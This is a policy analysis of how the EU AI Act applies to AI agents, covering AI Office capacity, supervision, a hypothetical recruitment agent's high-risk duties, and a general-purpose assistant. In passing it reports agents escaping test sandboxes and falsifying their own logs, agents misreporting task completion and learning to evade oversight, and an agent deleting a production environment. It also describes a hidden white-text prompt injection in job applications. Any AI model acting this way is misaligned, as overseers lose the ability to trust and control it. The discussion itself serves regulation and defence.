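The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In June, Pisonero Hernández put the number working on AI safety more broadly at 40 of the office's 140 staff, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The two counts probably overlap.

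The evaluation unit has roughly one person for each of the more than 30 companies to be questioned. The outside investigation of a single incident at OpenAI took three people six days. The AI Office could manage a few such investigations at once, but it could not examine every provider so closely. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported in the summer that the office was recruiting.

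A scientific panel of 60 independent experts gives the AI Office some extra capacity. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and the Commission can appoint them directly to evaluate a model. The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk at EU level. An alert can lead to an evaluation even when the provider's documents look complete.

In August 2025, MLex reported that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations during the year before its own powers took effect. But the Commission appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so the panel couldn't raise alerts for most of that year.

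The panel has since turned to the risks from agents. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page records a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI systems that improve themselves. But the panel's members are part-time advisers with other jobs, and they can't replace permanent staff who follow the same lab from one model to the next.

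The Commission is also trying to buy expertise. The agent-evaluation contract in its call for tenders could provide tests that the AI Office can reuse on many models. In July, Virkkunen announced another call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate AI, especially for cybersecurity (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The added capacity is meant to be operational by 2027, so it will probably come too late for the first assessment of the OpenAI and Anthropic replies.

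The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on GPAI models. Their reports could help the small office choose its cases. If someone inside a lab reported an early warning, like the one an OpenAI team noticed in May, the office would know that relevant logs existed and could request them.

### Who supervises an agent

The AI Office always supervises the GPAI model, but another authority may supervise the agent built on it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out which authority supervises what under the prohibitions and transparency duties, the main AI-system rules that authorities can already enforce. The table adds the Digital Omnibus's rule on corporate groups.

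| Who makes the model and the agent | Who supervises the agent |
|---|---|
| One company | AI Office |
| Two companies in the same group | AI Office |
| Two unrelated companies | National authority |
| Two unrelated companies, with the agent built into a designated very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |

Agents used by EU institutions are under the European Data Protection Supervisor, and the Omnibus's exceptions for some regulated sectors still apply.

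Without the rule about groups, a lab could develop its model in one subsidiary and sell its agent through another, and different authorities would supervise the two products. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can trace a problem from the agent back to the model without having to ask another authority for help.

The division is harder to work with when the companies are unrelated. The software firm from earlier sections, for example, builds a refund agent on a lab's model. If the agent fails to tell shoppers they are talking to an AI, the national authority can resolve the problem with just the firm. But if the agent starts manipulating shoppers into giving up refunds, the cause could be the firm's instructions, the model's training, or a combination. The national authority can examine the agent and the AI Office can examine the model, but neither supervises both.

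The firm can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the lab has broken the rules. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the firm's views before closing the case without a decision against the lab. This gives a small company some influence over proceedings against a much larger supplier, but the company still has to show that the fault lies in a model it can't inspect.

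The Commission said that effective enforcement would depend on governments properly designating national authorities and giving them enough resources, but it did not say how many member states had working authorities when enforcement began. Many governments had already been late in setting them up. Where a country has no working authority, an independent firm's transparency duties for its agent still apply, but there may be nobody to enforce them. A lab selling a similar agent of its own would be supervised by the AI Office from the start.

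### The case for starting with dialogue

The AI Office has good reasons to begin by talking to companies. It is new to enforcement and has few staff, and the labs know far more than it does about their own models. The facts of an incident can also take weeks to emerge, as they did after the Hugging Face breach. A regulator that decided that case in the first week would have relied on very incomplete information.

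Dialogue can also produce changes faster than a fine. If a lab agrees to limit its agents' internet access during tests, the change helps as soon as the lab updates its settings. A fine could take years and then be challenged in court. The Commission need not rely on trust, because it can make a lab's commitments binding and reopen a closed case if the lab breaks them.

Uncertainty about whether the Act covers internal testing is another reason for the Commission to be careful. If the Commission opened a weak case over an unreleased model and lost, every lab would know that its internal tests were outside the Act. Good evidence about what happened, and about which models the companies had already released, would make a loss less likely.

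### The case for going further

Critics think requests for information are too weak unless further action follows. In the open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other civil-society groups call on EU leaders to support the Act's full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined the appeal. The signatories mainly worry that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to independently check claims about training compute and test results.

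The events of 2026 support this concern. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided before October insufficient. In the RubyGems case, only OpenAI had the full logs. A formal request can compel the company to hand over such records, but the AI Office has to know what to ask for and judge whether the records are accurate. That is difficult to judge when agents have falsified parts of them, as METR found in the Hugging Face case.

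Written answers are also poorly suited to some of the Commission's questions. A lab can describe its sandbox in detail and sincerely believe it is secure, as OpenAI presumably did before July. Finding out whether it is secure requires skilled evaluators to run capable agents inside it and see whether the agents get out. The Commission can require this access, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

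The AI Office was right to start with requests, and four months is not long for a new regulator. The most useful next step would be to evaluate OpenAI's and Anthropic's current models and test environments, whether or not the Commission also opens proceedings. An evaluation could show, before another agent escapes, whether the companies' changes work. Formal proceedings would be slower, but they could lead to a decision on whether the Act covers models in testing, which a court could then review.

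## An agent sold for recruitment: the high-risk duties applied

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment agent on another company's model and starts selling it to EU employers in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties for Annex III uses take effect. An employer connects the agent to its applicant database, e-mail and calendar, and 500 people apply for a job. The agent reads the applications, ranks the candidates, books interviews with the best 30 and sends rejections to the other 470. The software firm is the agent's provider, and the employer is its deployer.

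### Why the agent is high-risk

Annex III, point 4(a) covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including by filtering applications and evaluating candidates, and the agent does both. Nannini and colleagues point out that the provider's own description of the technology doesn't affect the classification, so the firm couldn't avoid it by calling its product a "hiring assistant".

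Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence decisions. To qualify, a system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
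- prepare for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so the firm could not rely on it by arguing that the ranking only prepares for a recruiter's decision. The term "profiling" comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. Ranking applicants clearly qualifies. The firm's argument would be weak even without the profiling rule, because a recruiter who reads only the top 30 applications has left the other 470 decisions to the agent.

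The firm could sell the interview scheduler separately. A tool that only finds free slots in two calendars might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. But Nannini and colleagues place scheduling that depends on applicants' attributes under point 4(a), so a scheduler that gave stronger candidates earlier slots would be high-risk.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Rejecting candidates without any human involvement would probably fall under that rule, so the employer has a reason to involve a recruiter whatever the AI Act requires.

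### Risks and data

Article 9 requires the firm to run a risk management process for as long as the agent is in use. The firm has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For this agent, the risks include rejecting qualified people because of something that correlates with their sex, age or ethnic origin, and sending one applicant's details to another. The firm also has to decide which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval.

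The process must cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. For example, an employer in a hurry might switch off every approval step. The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), keeps the Act's definition of misuse, which includes interactions with other AI systems. In recruitment, applicants can use agents too. If the firm tested its product only on applications written by people, it wouldn't know how the product ranks hundreds of applications that agents have tailored to the job advertisement.

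Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine the data for biases. The software firm didn't train the underlying model and can't inspect most of the text the model learned from. It controls its own fine-tuning and test data, so most of its practical work under Article 10 will concern these. If the firm tested the agent only on British engineering graduates, it would learn little about how the agent treats applicants for warehouse jobs in Poland.

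To test for bias, the firm may need sensitive data such as applicants' ethnic origin. The Digital Omnibus made such data easier to use by extending the legal basis for certain bias-detection work, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Article 10 fits agents less well once they are in use. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the article's rules presuppose a finite dataset that exists before release, whereas agents keep gathering information. If the recruitment agent searched the web for a candidate's name, it might find a trade-union post or a photograph showing a pregnancy and let this affect the ranking. Checking the training data would not prevent this, but the firm could do so under Article 9 by giving the agent no access to web search.

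### Logs and instructions

Article 12 requires the agent to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor how the agent works. For each application, a useful log would record the documents the agent read, the version of its instructions, every use of a tool, and who approved what. If each application involves ten actions, one vacancy produces at least 5,000 entries, so the firm would have to supply search tools too.

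The draft logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. When harm is irreversible, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and its cause. The Act's minimum is six months, which could be too short for a rejected applicant who learns of a pattern of discrimination a year later. But the logs contain personal data, which the GDPR doesn't allow companies to keep longer than necessary, so the firm would need to justify the period it chose.

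Software outside the agent should write these logs, because agents can falsify their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face breach.

Article 13 requires instructions that let the employer understand the agent's output and use it properly. They must state the system's intended purpose, level of accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. For an agent, they should also list every tool it can use and the narrowest permissions it needs, because the employer's IT staff will grant the access. The Article 50 transparency duty also matters for candidates because, as Nannini and colleagues note, someone who receives an agent's e-mail may not know that an AI system wrote it.

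### Accuracy over many steps

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the firm has to declare that level in the instructions. Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to process an application, gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and makes errors independently. The chance that it gets the whole application right is:

0.99^20 = 0.82

On average, 91 of the 500 applications would contain at least one error. The firm could truthfully declare 99 per cent accuracy per step, but an employer might think the figure applies to whole applications. To reach 99 per cent for whole applications, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95 per cent of the time, making about one-twentieth as many errors.

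Real errors are rarely independent, since an agent may correct a misread date or carry it into every later step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents fail, identifies this compounding as one of the main differences between agents and models that answer once. Many of the 91 errors could be harmless, such as a misspelt street name, but errors can cluster in one group of applicants. If the agent wrongly rejected five of 500 applicants, its error rate would be 1 per cent, but if all five were among 25 applicants returning from parental leave, the rate for that group would be 20 per cent. The firm should therefore report accuracy by group as well as overall.

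It is also unclear what an accurate ranking would be. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act's accuracy metric depends on a task having a correct answer, and many tasks given to agents have none. Two experienced recruiters can reasonably rank the same candidates differently. The firm could measure how often the agent agrees with a panel of recruiters, but an agent could score well by copying the panel's prejudices.

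This objection applies to only part of the agent's work. The firm can check definitively whether the agent read an applicant's qualifications correctly and whether it booked a free slot. It can also test the ranking for consistency by submitting the same application under different names. No single percentage could show that the candidates are in the right order, so the firm would have to explain its ranking criteria and why they are relevant to the job.

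### Hidden instructions in an application

Article 15 also covers cybersecurity. An applicant could hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the agent to rank them first. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the system will later read. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise the Act for listing older kinds of attack, such as data poisoning, but not this one. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines it and has a short clause on threats to generative models.

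Syed and colleagues describe a benchmark with 1,054 test cases in which such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4. That model is old, so the figure is weak evidence about an agent sold in 2028. The attacks work because language models don't reliably separate instructions from the other text they read, and a recruitment agent has to read text from hundreds of strangers.

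Nannini and colleagues recommend using software outside the model to limit what the agent can do. A clever attacker may get around an instruction telling the model not to delete files. But if the connection to the database has no delete function, the agent can't delete anything from it. The recruitment agent needs to read one folder of applications and write to one calendar, but it doesn't need to see the rest of the personnel department's mail.

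Restricted permissions wouldn't stop the white-text attack, however, because the agent is allowed to rank candidates. The firm would need other measures, such as removing invisible text before the agent reads a file and ranking each application a second time with a separate system.

### What a person can check

Article 14 requires the firm to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that the provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The amount of oversight depends on the risks, the agent's autonomy and the context.

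The most thorough approach would be to check everything. If each of the 500 applications needs ten actions and a person checks each action for one minute, the review takes:

500 × 10 × 1 minute = 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours

That is two working weeks. In that time, a recruiter could spend ten minutes reading each application without using an agent. The review would also be monotonous, because an agent that gets 99 per cent of its actions right would give the reviewer only about one mistake to find every 100 minutes. Syed and colleagues list "approval fatigue" among the problems of systems that keep asking people for consent.

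Article 14 doesn't require this, because the oversight measures need only be proportionate. Nannini and colleagues distinguish reviewing actions afterwards, intervening while the agent works, and monitoring the system continuously. The firm could combine them. A recruiter might check a sample of the extracted data each week, receive an alert when two interviews clash, and approve every rejection before it goes out. At two minutes each, approving 470 rejections would take just under 16 hours. While a rejection waits for approval, the agent can continue with actions that don't depend on it, such as booking other candidates' interviews.

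A recruiter can read a summary in two minutes but may not have time to question it. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. The firm can test whether recruiters catch mistakes by planting 20 clearly wrong rejections among the real ones. If they catch only 12, the firm can't rely on their approval as a safeguard. It might then ask them to judge some applications before they see the agent's ranking.

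The overseer also needs reliable information. Nannini and colleagues describe tests in which agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed they had not. They add that reinforcement learning can teach a model to avoid oversight if doing so earned rewards in training. Instructing the agent to cooperate with the recruiter is therefore not enough. The approval step should be in the mail server, so that no rejection can be sent until a recruiter releases it, whatever the agent reports.

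### Actions that can't be undone

The Act requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. If the employer has not set up prior approval and the agent sends a rejection every two seconds, it would send all 470 in under 16 minutes. A recruiter who noticed a mistake after ten minutes and pressed the button at once would stop 170 rejections, but the agent would already have sent the other 300.

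Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that Article 14 treats halting as straightforward, while agents can take irreversible actions and may have no clear safe state to return to. They mention Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. Stopping an agent after such a deletion doesn't restore what it deleted.

Recruitment is a milder case. Syed and colleagues put personnel systems in their second-highest risk tier, for harm that is significant but recoverable. That description fits a double-booked interview, but a wrong rejection is recoverable only if somebody discovers it before the job is filled. Rejected applicants usually cannot tell that the agent misread their application.

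A stop button is worth having for this agent, but its value depends mostly on how much the agent can do before anyone presses it. The firm can make the button more useful by delaying actions that are hard to reverse. If the agent held all its rejections for 24 hours, the recruiter in the example could cancel all 470, and applicants would lose very little by waiting a day. The firm also has to define a safe state for an agent that stops halfway. In that state, the system could keep existing interview bookings, block all outgoing messages, and give the recruiter a list of candidates who haven't received an answer.

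### From the conformity assessment to daily use

Before selling the agent, the firm must complete a conformity assessment, checking its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. Providers of recruitment systems do this themselves, so no independent expert has to confirm that the oversight works or that the accuracy figures are right. Before the sale, the firm must also sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the agent in an EU database.

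Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on how the agent performs after it is sold. The firm would learn little from small samples. If the share of wrong actions doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, a check of 100 actions would find about two mistakes instead of one, which could easily be chance. A check of 5,000 would find about 100 instead of 50, a clear warning. Even the larger check would miss some errors, because the employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

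The employer holds most of the data that the firm needs, and has its own duties under Article 26:

- follow the instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the agent, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it may present a risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
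- inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using the agent at the workplace;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

Under the duty to assign oversight, an employer that bought the agent to save two weeks of work must still pay somebody to spend 16 hours on rejections, and must give that person the authority to overrule the ranking. Most private employers don't have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise this gap because discrimination is one of the main dangers in recruitment.

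An employer can also become a provider. If it reconfigured the agent to decide which existing staff to promote, it would change the purpose the firm had assessed. Under Article 25, the employer would then take over the provider's duties for the modified agent.

### When an agent has changed too much

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after the sale that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A model update from the upstream lab could qualify. The definition is harder to apply when the agent's behaviour changes through use, without an update.

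Nannini and colleagues distinguish three situations, which the following table applies to the recruitment agent.

| What happens | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adapts in ways the provider expected and tested | It chooses between two approved calendar tools | No substantial modification |
| The agent keeps learning after the sale | It adjusts its parameters after each hiring decision | Possible substantial modification, unless the provider planned and assessed the change |
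| New behaviour emerges that nobody planned | It remembers which candidates the recruiter liked and gradually favours two universities | Possible substantial modification, but hard to detect and date |

Under Article 43, a system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment, because these don't count as substantial modifications. The firm could specify, for example, that the agent may learn an employer's preferred interview times. A statement that it may "adapt to recruiters' preferences" would probably be too vague, because it would also cover learning to prefer male candidates.

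The example of the two universities shows why the agent's memory is a difficult case. The agent's parameters stay the same and each note it stores may be accurate, but after 30 vacancies the notes could have changed its ranking enough to disadvantage older applicants or those from abroad. It would be hard to identify when the agent stopped being the product that the firm assessed.

EU product law generally has trouble with this kind of change. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, a software change is substantial if it alters the product's functions in an unforeseen way and increases the risk, and the modified product is then supplied or put into service. Nannini and colleagues argue that this test suits separate updates but not continuous adaptation, and they call the mismatch the deepest structural tension in the present framework.

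### Whether a drifting agent can be sold at all

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behavior drifts untraceably "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements" of the Act. They reason that a provider must know whether the agent still behaves as it did when it was assessed. If the provider can't detect a change, it can't show that the agent remains accurate and robust, that people can oversee it, or that its logs and monitoring work. The provider therefore can't lawfully put the agent on the market.

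This claim is out of date on timing, because it described the requirements as already binding before the Omnibus postponed them. Until December 2027, a firm can sell a recruitment agent whose behaviour drifts without breaching the high-risk rules. After that, the exemption for older systems would cover the agent unless its design changed significantly. The firm could argue that drift is not a design change because nobody redesigned the agent, and it is unclear under the Act whether that argument is correct.

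For an agent sold in January 2028, the reasoning is mostly sound. Article 12 expressly requires logs that help to identify substantial modifications, so a provider whose logs can't do this has a compliance problem even if the agent performs well. The other requirements are less absolute than the conclusion implies, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and Article 9 allows some remaining risk. A firm that could trace most changes, and had limited the harm from the rest, would have a reasonable case that it complies.

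The conclusion also depends heavily on the word "untraceable", and the firm can design the agent to avoid much of that problem. It could clear the agent's memory after each vacancy, which would stop the preference for two universities from building up. If employers want the agent to keep its memory, the firm could save a weekly copy of the agent's memory, tools and instructions. Nannini and colleagues recommend such snapshots, together with continuous monitoring and a set threshold for reassessment.

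Suppose the firm also keeps 200 old applications as a fixed test and has the agent rank them every week. It first runs the original version several times and finds that 27 to 29 of the top 30 candidates stay the same. If the overlap falls to 19 in June, something has changed, and the firm can compare the snapshots to find out what. The test would miss a change that affected only new applications, or only how the agent writes to candidates.

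Nannini and colleagues are more pessimistic about the available tools, and say there are no validated ways yet to measure drift in multi-agent systems. That is a good reason to be cautious with those systems, but a single agent that ranks applications for one kind of job is much easier to test. Their conclusion therefore rules out some recruitment agents, such as one with permanent memory and no snapshots, but not all of them.

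### How far the standards have got

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but it gives a provider a presumption of conformity once the European Commission has reviewed the standard and its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard and "EN" an adopted one.

| Standard | Subject | Stage reached | Content that matters for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
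| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry since 7 May 2026 | Characteristics that create risk, including autonomy; foreseeable misuse |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry since 28 May 2026 | Events that may indicate a substantial modification |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 | Reaction times, overload, reversal and safe states |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry since May 2026 | Prompt injection and threats to generative models |
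| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted on 12 July 2026 | Monitoring after sale |

The adoption date for EN 18286 comes from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The other standards are later than planned. A presentation from the Council of the EU gives August 2026 as the revised deadline for the standards. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the catalogue entry for prEN 18228, now lists publication for 30 March 2027, eight months before the duties begin. The Commission's review and the firm's own work both have to fit into those eight months.

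To save time, the standards bodies can skip the final vote on any of six heavily delayed drafts if the enquiry on that draft is positive. They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains. If an expert pointed out in summer 2026 that a draft omitted agents with memory, the first published version might still omit them.

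Outsiders have trouble following how AI standards are developed. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request matters especially for recruitment, because the provider does its own assessment, and a standard may be the most detailed test ever applied to its agent.

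None of the four drafts, which cover risk, logging, oversight and cybersecurity, names agents in its headings, but some of their content suits agents well. In *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, the contents list of the oversight draft includes sections on what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, on overloaded overseers, and on testing for automation bias. These are the problems behind the 83-hour review and the ten-minute delay. Gardhouse and Oueslati had asked in May for standards that explain how to oversee agents, manage the data they keep collecting, and measure performance on open-ended tasks. The oversight draft addresses the first request at least in part. All four drafts leave the main questions about data and accuracy to other standards.

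### The case for leaving methods open

The Act's defenders can reply that its high-risk duties are meant to set aims and leave the methods to providers. EU product law has long worked this way, and the approach has clear advantages for agents. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so the firm can use a 24-hour queue and a lock in the mail server. The stop button is only an example, because the text also allows "a similar procedure". If legislators had prescribed exact methods in 2024, they would probably have written them for programs that score a CV and then wait for a recruiter.

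The draft standards continue this approach. The risk draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set an acceptable level. The cybersecurity draft lets a provider use alternative measures if a technique isn't reasonably attainable and the provider justifies its choice in the documentation. A small firm could therefore meet the aim with simple restrictions on its agent, rather than buying a monitoring system designed for a bank.

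This defence is convincing for oversight, logging and cybersecurity, where the aims are clear and the recruitment firm has practical ways to meet them. It is weaker for the accuracy of a ranking and for drift, because there is no agreed measure of success. The firm would choose the measure, set the acceptable level and assess itself against both. If it chose badly, a national authority might find out only after a rejected applicant complained, and many applicants would never know they had a reason to complain.

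## A general-purpose assistant with no fixed purpose

The recruitment agent was easy to classify because its provider sold it for one listed use. Suppose a company sells an assistant that can browse the web, send e-mails and make payments, and will attempt almost any task a customer types. In January 2028, one customer tells it to run a snack shop. Another, a lender with 12 staff, tells it to assess 300 loan applicants a month. The software is the same, but the Act barely regulates the first use and treats the second as high-risk.

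### An AI shopkeeper

Anthropic tried the first use in 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, its model Claude had to choose the stock for a small vending machine in the company's office, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers of speciality drinks and adjusted its orders to what employees wanted. But it also sold novelty metal cubes for less than they cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and didn't notice that they were exploiting its pricing. By the end of the month the business had lost money. At one point Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When somebody pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

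Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. The company used newer models and better oversight tools, including a second agent that acted as chief executive, and the shop in its offices did much better. The same system then ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Good results in a provider's own office may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will cope with other people's customers.

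If Anthropic repeated the experiment in Dublin today, it would be both provider and deployer, because it would be putting the agent into service for its own use. If it supplied the agent to an Irish newspaper, the newspaper would be the deployer. Annex III doesn't list running a shop, so the agent would not be high-risk in either case. The table compares the duties for running the shop with those for assessing loan applicants, once the high-risk rules apply.

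| Duty | Running a snack shop | Assessing loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices (Article 5) | Yes | Yes |
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Yes | Yes |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Yes, unless it is obvious | Yes, if the assistant contacts applicants |
| Manage risks, keep logs, ensure accuracy and human oversight | No | Yes |
| Complete a conformity assessment before release | No | Yes |
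| Assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | No | Yes, by the lender |
| Explain individual decisions on request (Article 86) | No | Yes, by the lender |

The provider of the underlying model has the same duties in both cases.

The light treatment is reasonable for a snack shop, whose owner bears most of the losses and can switch the agent off, but it is harder to defend for larger businesses. Annex III lists uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and it does not cover uses that risk only ordinary commercial losses. An agent that handles €10 million of a manufacturer's purchasing is therefore in the same tier as the snack shop's agent. If it paid the money to a fraudster, the manufacturer might have a claim in contract law, but the Act would not have required anyone to test the agent first.

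### Manipulation and disclosure

An agent instructed to maximise profit may learn that pressure and deception increase sales. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both provisions apply whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a provider would need to show more than that it never intended the agent to manipulate anyone.

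Article 5's requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of bad behaviour. If the shop agent falsely tells a customer that only two chocolate bars are left, it may break consumer law, but losing €2 is not significant harm. Article 5 could apply if the same assistant sold furniture, learned that a customer was deep in debt, and used invented deadlines to push her into a €6,000 purchase on credit. Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The provider of a low-tier assistant therefore has a reason to test how the assistant sells when a business asks it for the highest possible revenue.

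The disclosure duty in Article 50 matters most when the agent deals with outsiders. Anthropic's employees knew that an AI ran their vending machine, but a wholesaler who receives an order by e-mail might not know that an AI sent it. The wholesaler is dealing with the shop's owner if the owner reads a draft and sends it, but with an AI system if the assistant sends the order and answers the replies by itself. In the second case, the provider should have designed the system to make this clear. One simple way would be to include a line in every message and prevent the provider's customers from removing it. A single notice at the start of a long exchange may not be enough, since an agent can later make promises that only a person could keep, as Claude did when it said it would turn up in a blazer.

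The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) contain more detailed advice. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, 13 days before the duties took effect, but the guidelines apply only once it has formally adopted them in every EU language. There is also a new code of practice on transparency, but neither document can change Article 50, which makes no exception for agents.

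### Assessing loan applicants

Annex III, point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain which kinds of lending this includes. Small differences in the lender's instructions can change whether a system is covered.

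| What the lender asks the assistant to do | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score people who apply for consumer credit or a mortgage | Yes | Such credit is an essential private service |
| Assess people's creditworthiness and set their interest rates in one process | Yes | The process includes evaluating creditworthiness |
| Score people who apply for holiday loans | No, if this is the only purpose | Leisure loans are not essential |
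| Assess a company from its accounts | No | Point 5(b) protects only natural persons |
| Check applicants' documents for forgery | No, if this is the main purpose | The Act excepts the detection of financial fraud |
| Help applicants to understand the form | No | The assistant takes no part in the assessment |

The lender in the example offers consumer credit, so its use is high-risk. This would still be true if an employee approved every decision. According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, although it can help to show that the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. Like the recruitment firm, the lender can't use the exemption for such tasks, because predicting whether somebody will repay is profiling.

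The draft limits the burden by requiring a system that produces credit scores for several purposes to meet the high-risk requirements only for the high-risk purpose. By the same reasoning, a provider that sold the assistant for both lending and shopkeeping would have to show that it assesses borrowers accurately, but could leave how it prices snacks out of the conformity assessment.

Unlike most private employers, the lender also has to assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights before it starts using the system. Uuk reports that the Commission has drafted a template for this assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the national authority.

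### How to tell what the provider intended

The assistant's legal tier depends on the purpose that the provider describes in its own materials. This differs slightly from the comparison so far, which assumes that the tier depends on how customers use the assistant. The provider must decide on the purpose before release, when it may not know that a lender will become a customer.

A provider can therefore try to avoid the high-risk duties by stating that nobody may use its assistant for credit decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether authorities must accept such a statement or can look at how people actually use the assistant. If the statement were always enough, a provider could sell to every bank in Europe and still avoid the duties, but if it were never enough, the provider would be responsible for uses it had honestly tried to prevent.

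The draft guidelines take a middle position. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. "Merely asserting" an exclusion is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials.

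Consider how four versions of the same assistant would fare:

- The first provider advertises help with "any business task" and excludes nothing. Its assistant is high-risk.
- The second bans credit decisions in its terms of service, but its website offers a "loan officer" template. Its assistant is high-risk too, because the template promotes what the terms prohibit.
- The third excludes credit decisions and every other Annex III use in its terms, instructions, advertising and examples. Its assistant is not high-risk, even if it would assess borrowers very well.
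- The fourth has the same exclusions in its terms and instructions, but its advertising still promises help with "any business task". Its assistant is probably high-risk, because the advertising doesn't consistently reflect the limits.

Gardhouse and colleagues summarise the draft more strictly, saying that a disclaimer fails if the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The draft uses those words only to describe systems whose providers have not consistently excluded such uses. The outcome of the third case depends on this difference, because lending is a feasible and foreseeable use of almost any capable assistant. On the stricter reading, even a careful provider might not be able to exclude it.

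The draft also requires only that a provider's descriptions be consistent. It doesn't require the third provider to make its assistant refuse loan assessments, or to check whether any of its customers are lenders. A provider could therefore exclude a use consistently in its documents and still earn money from it.

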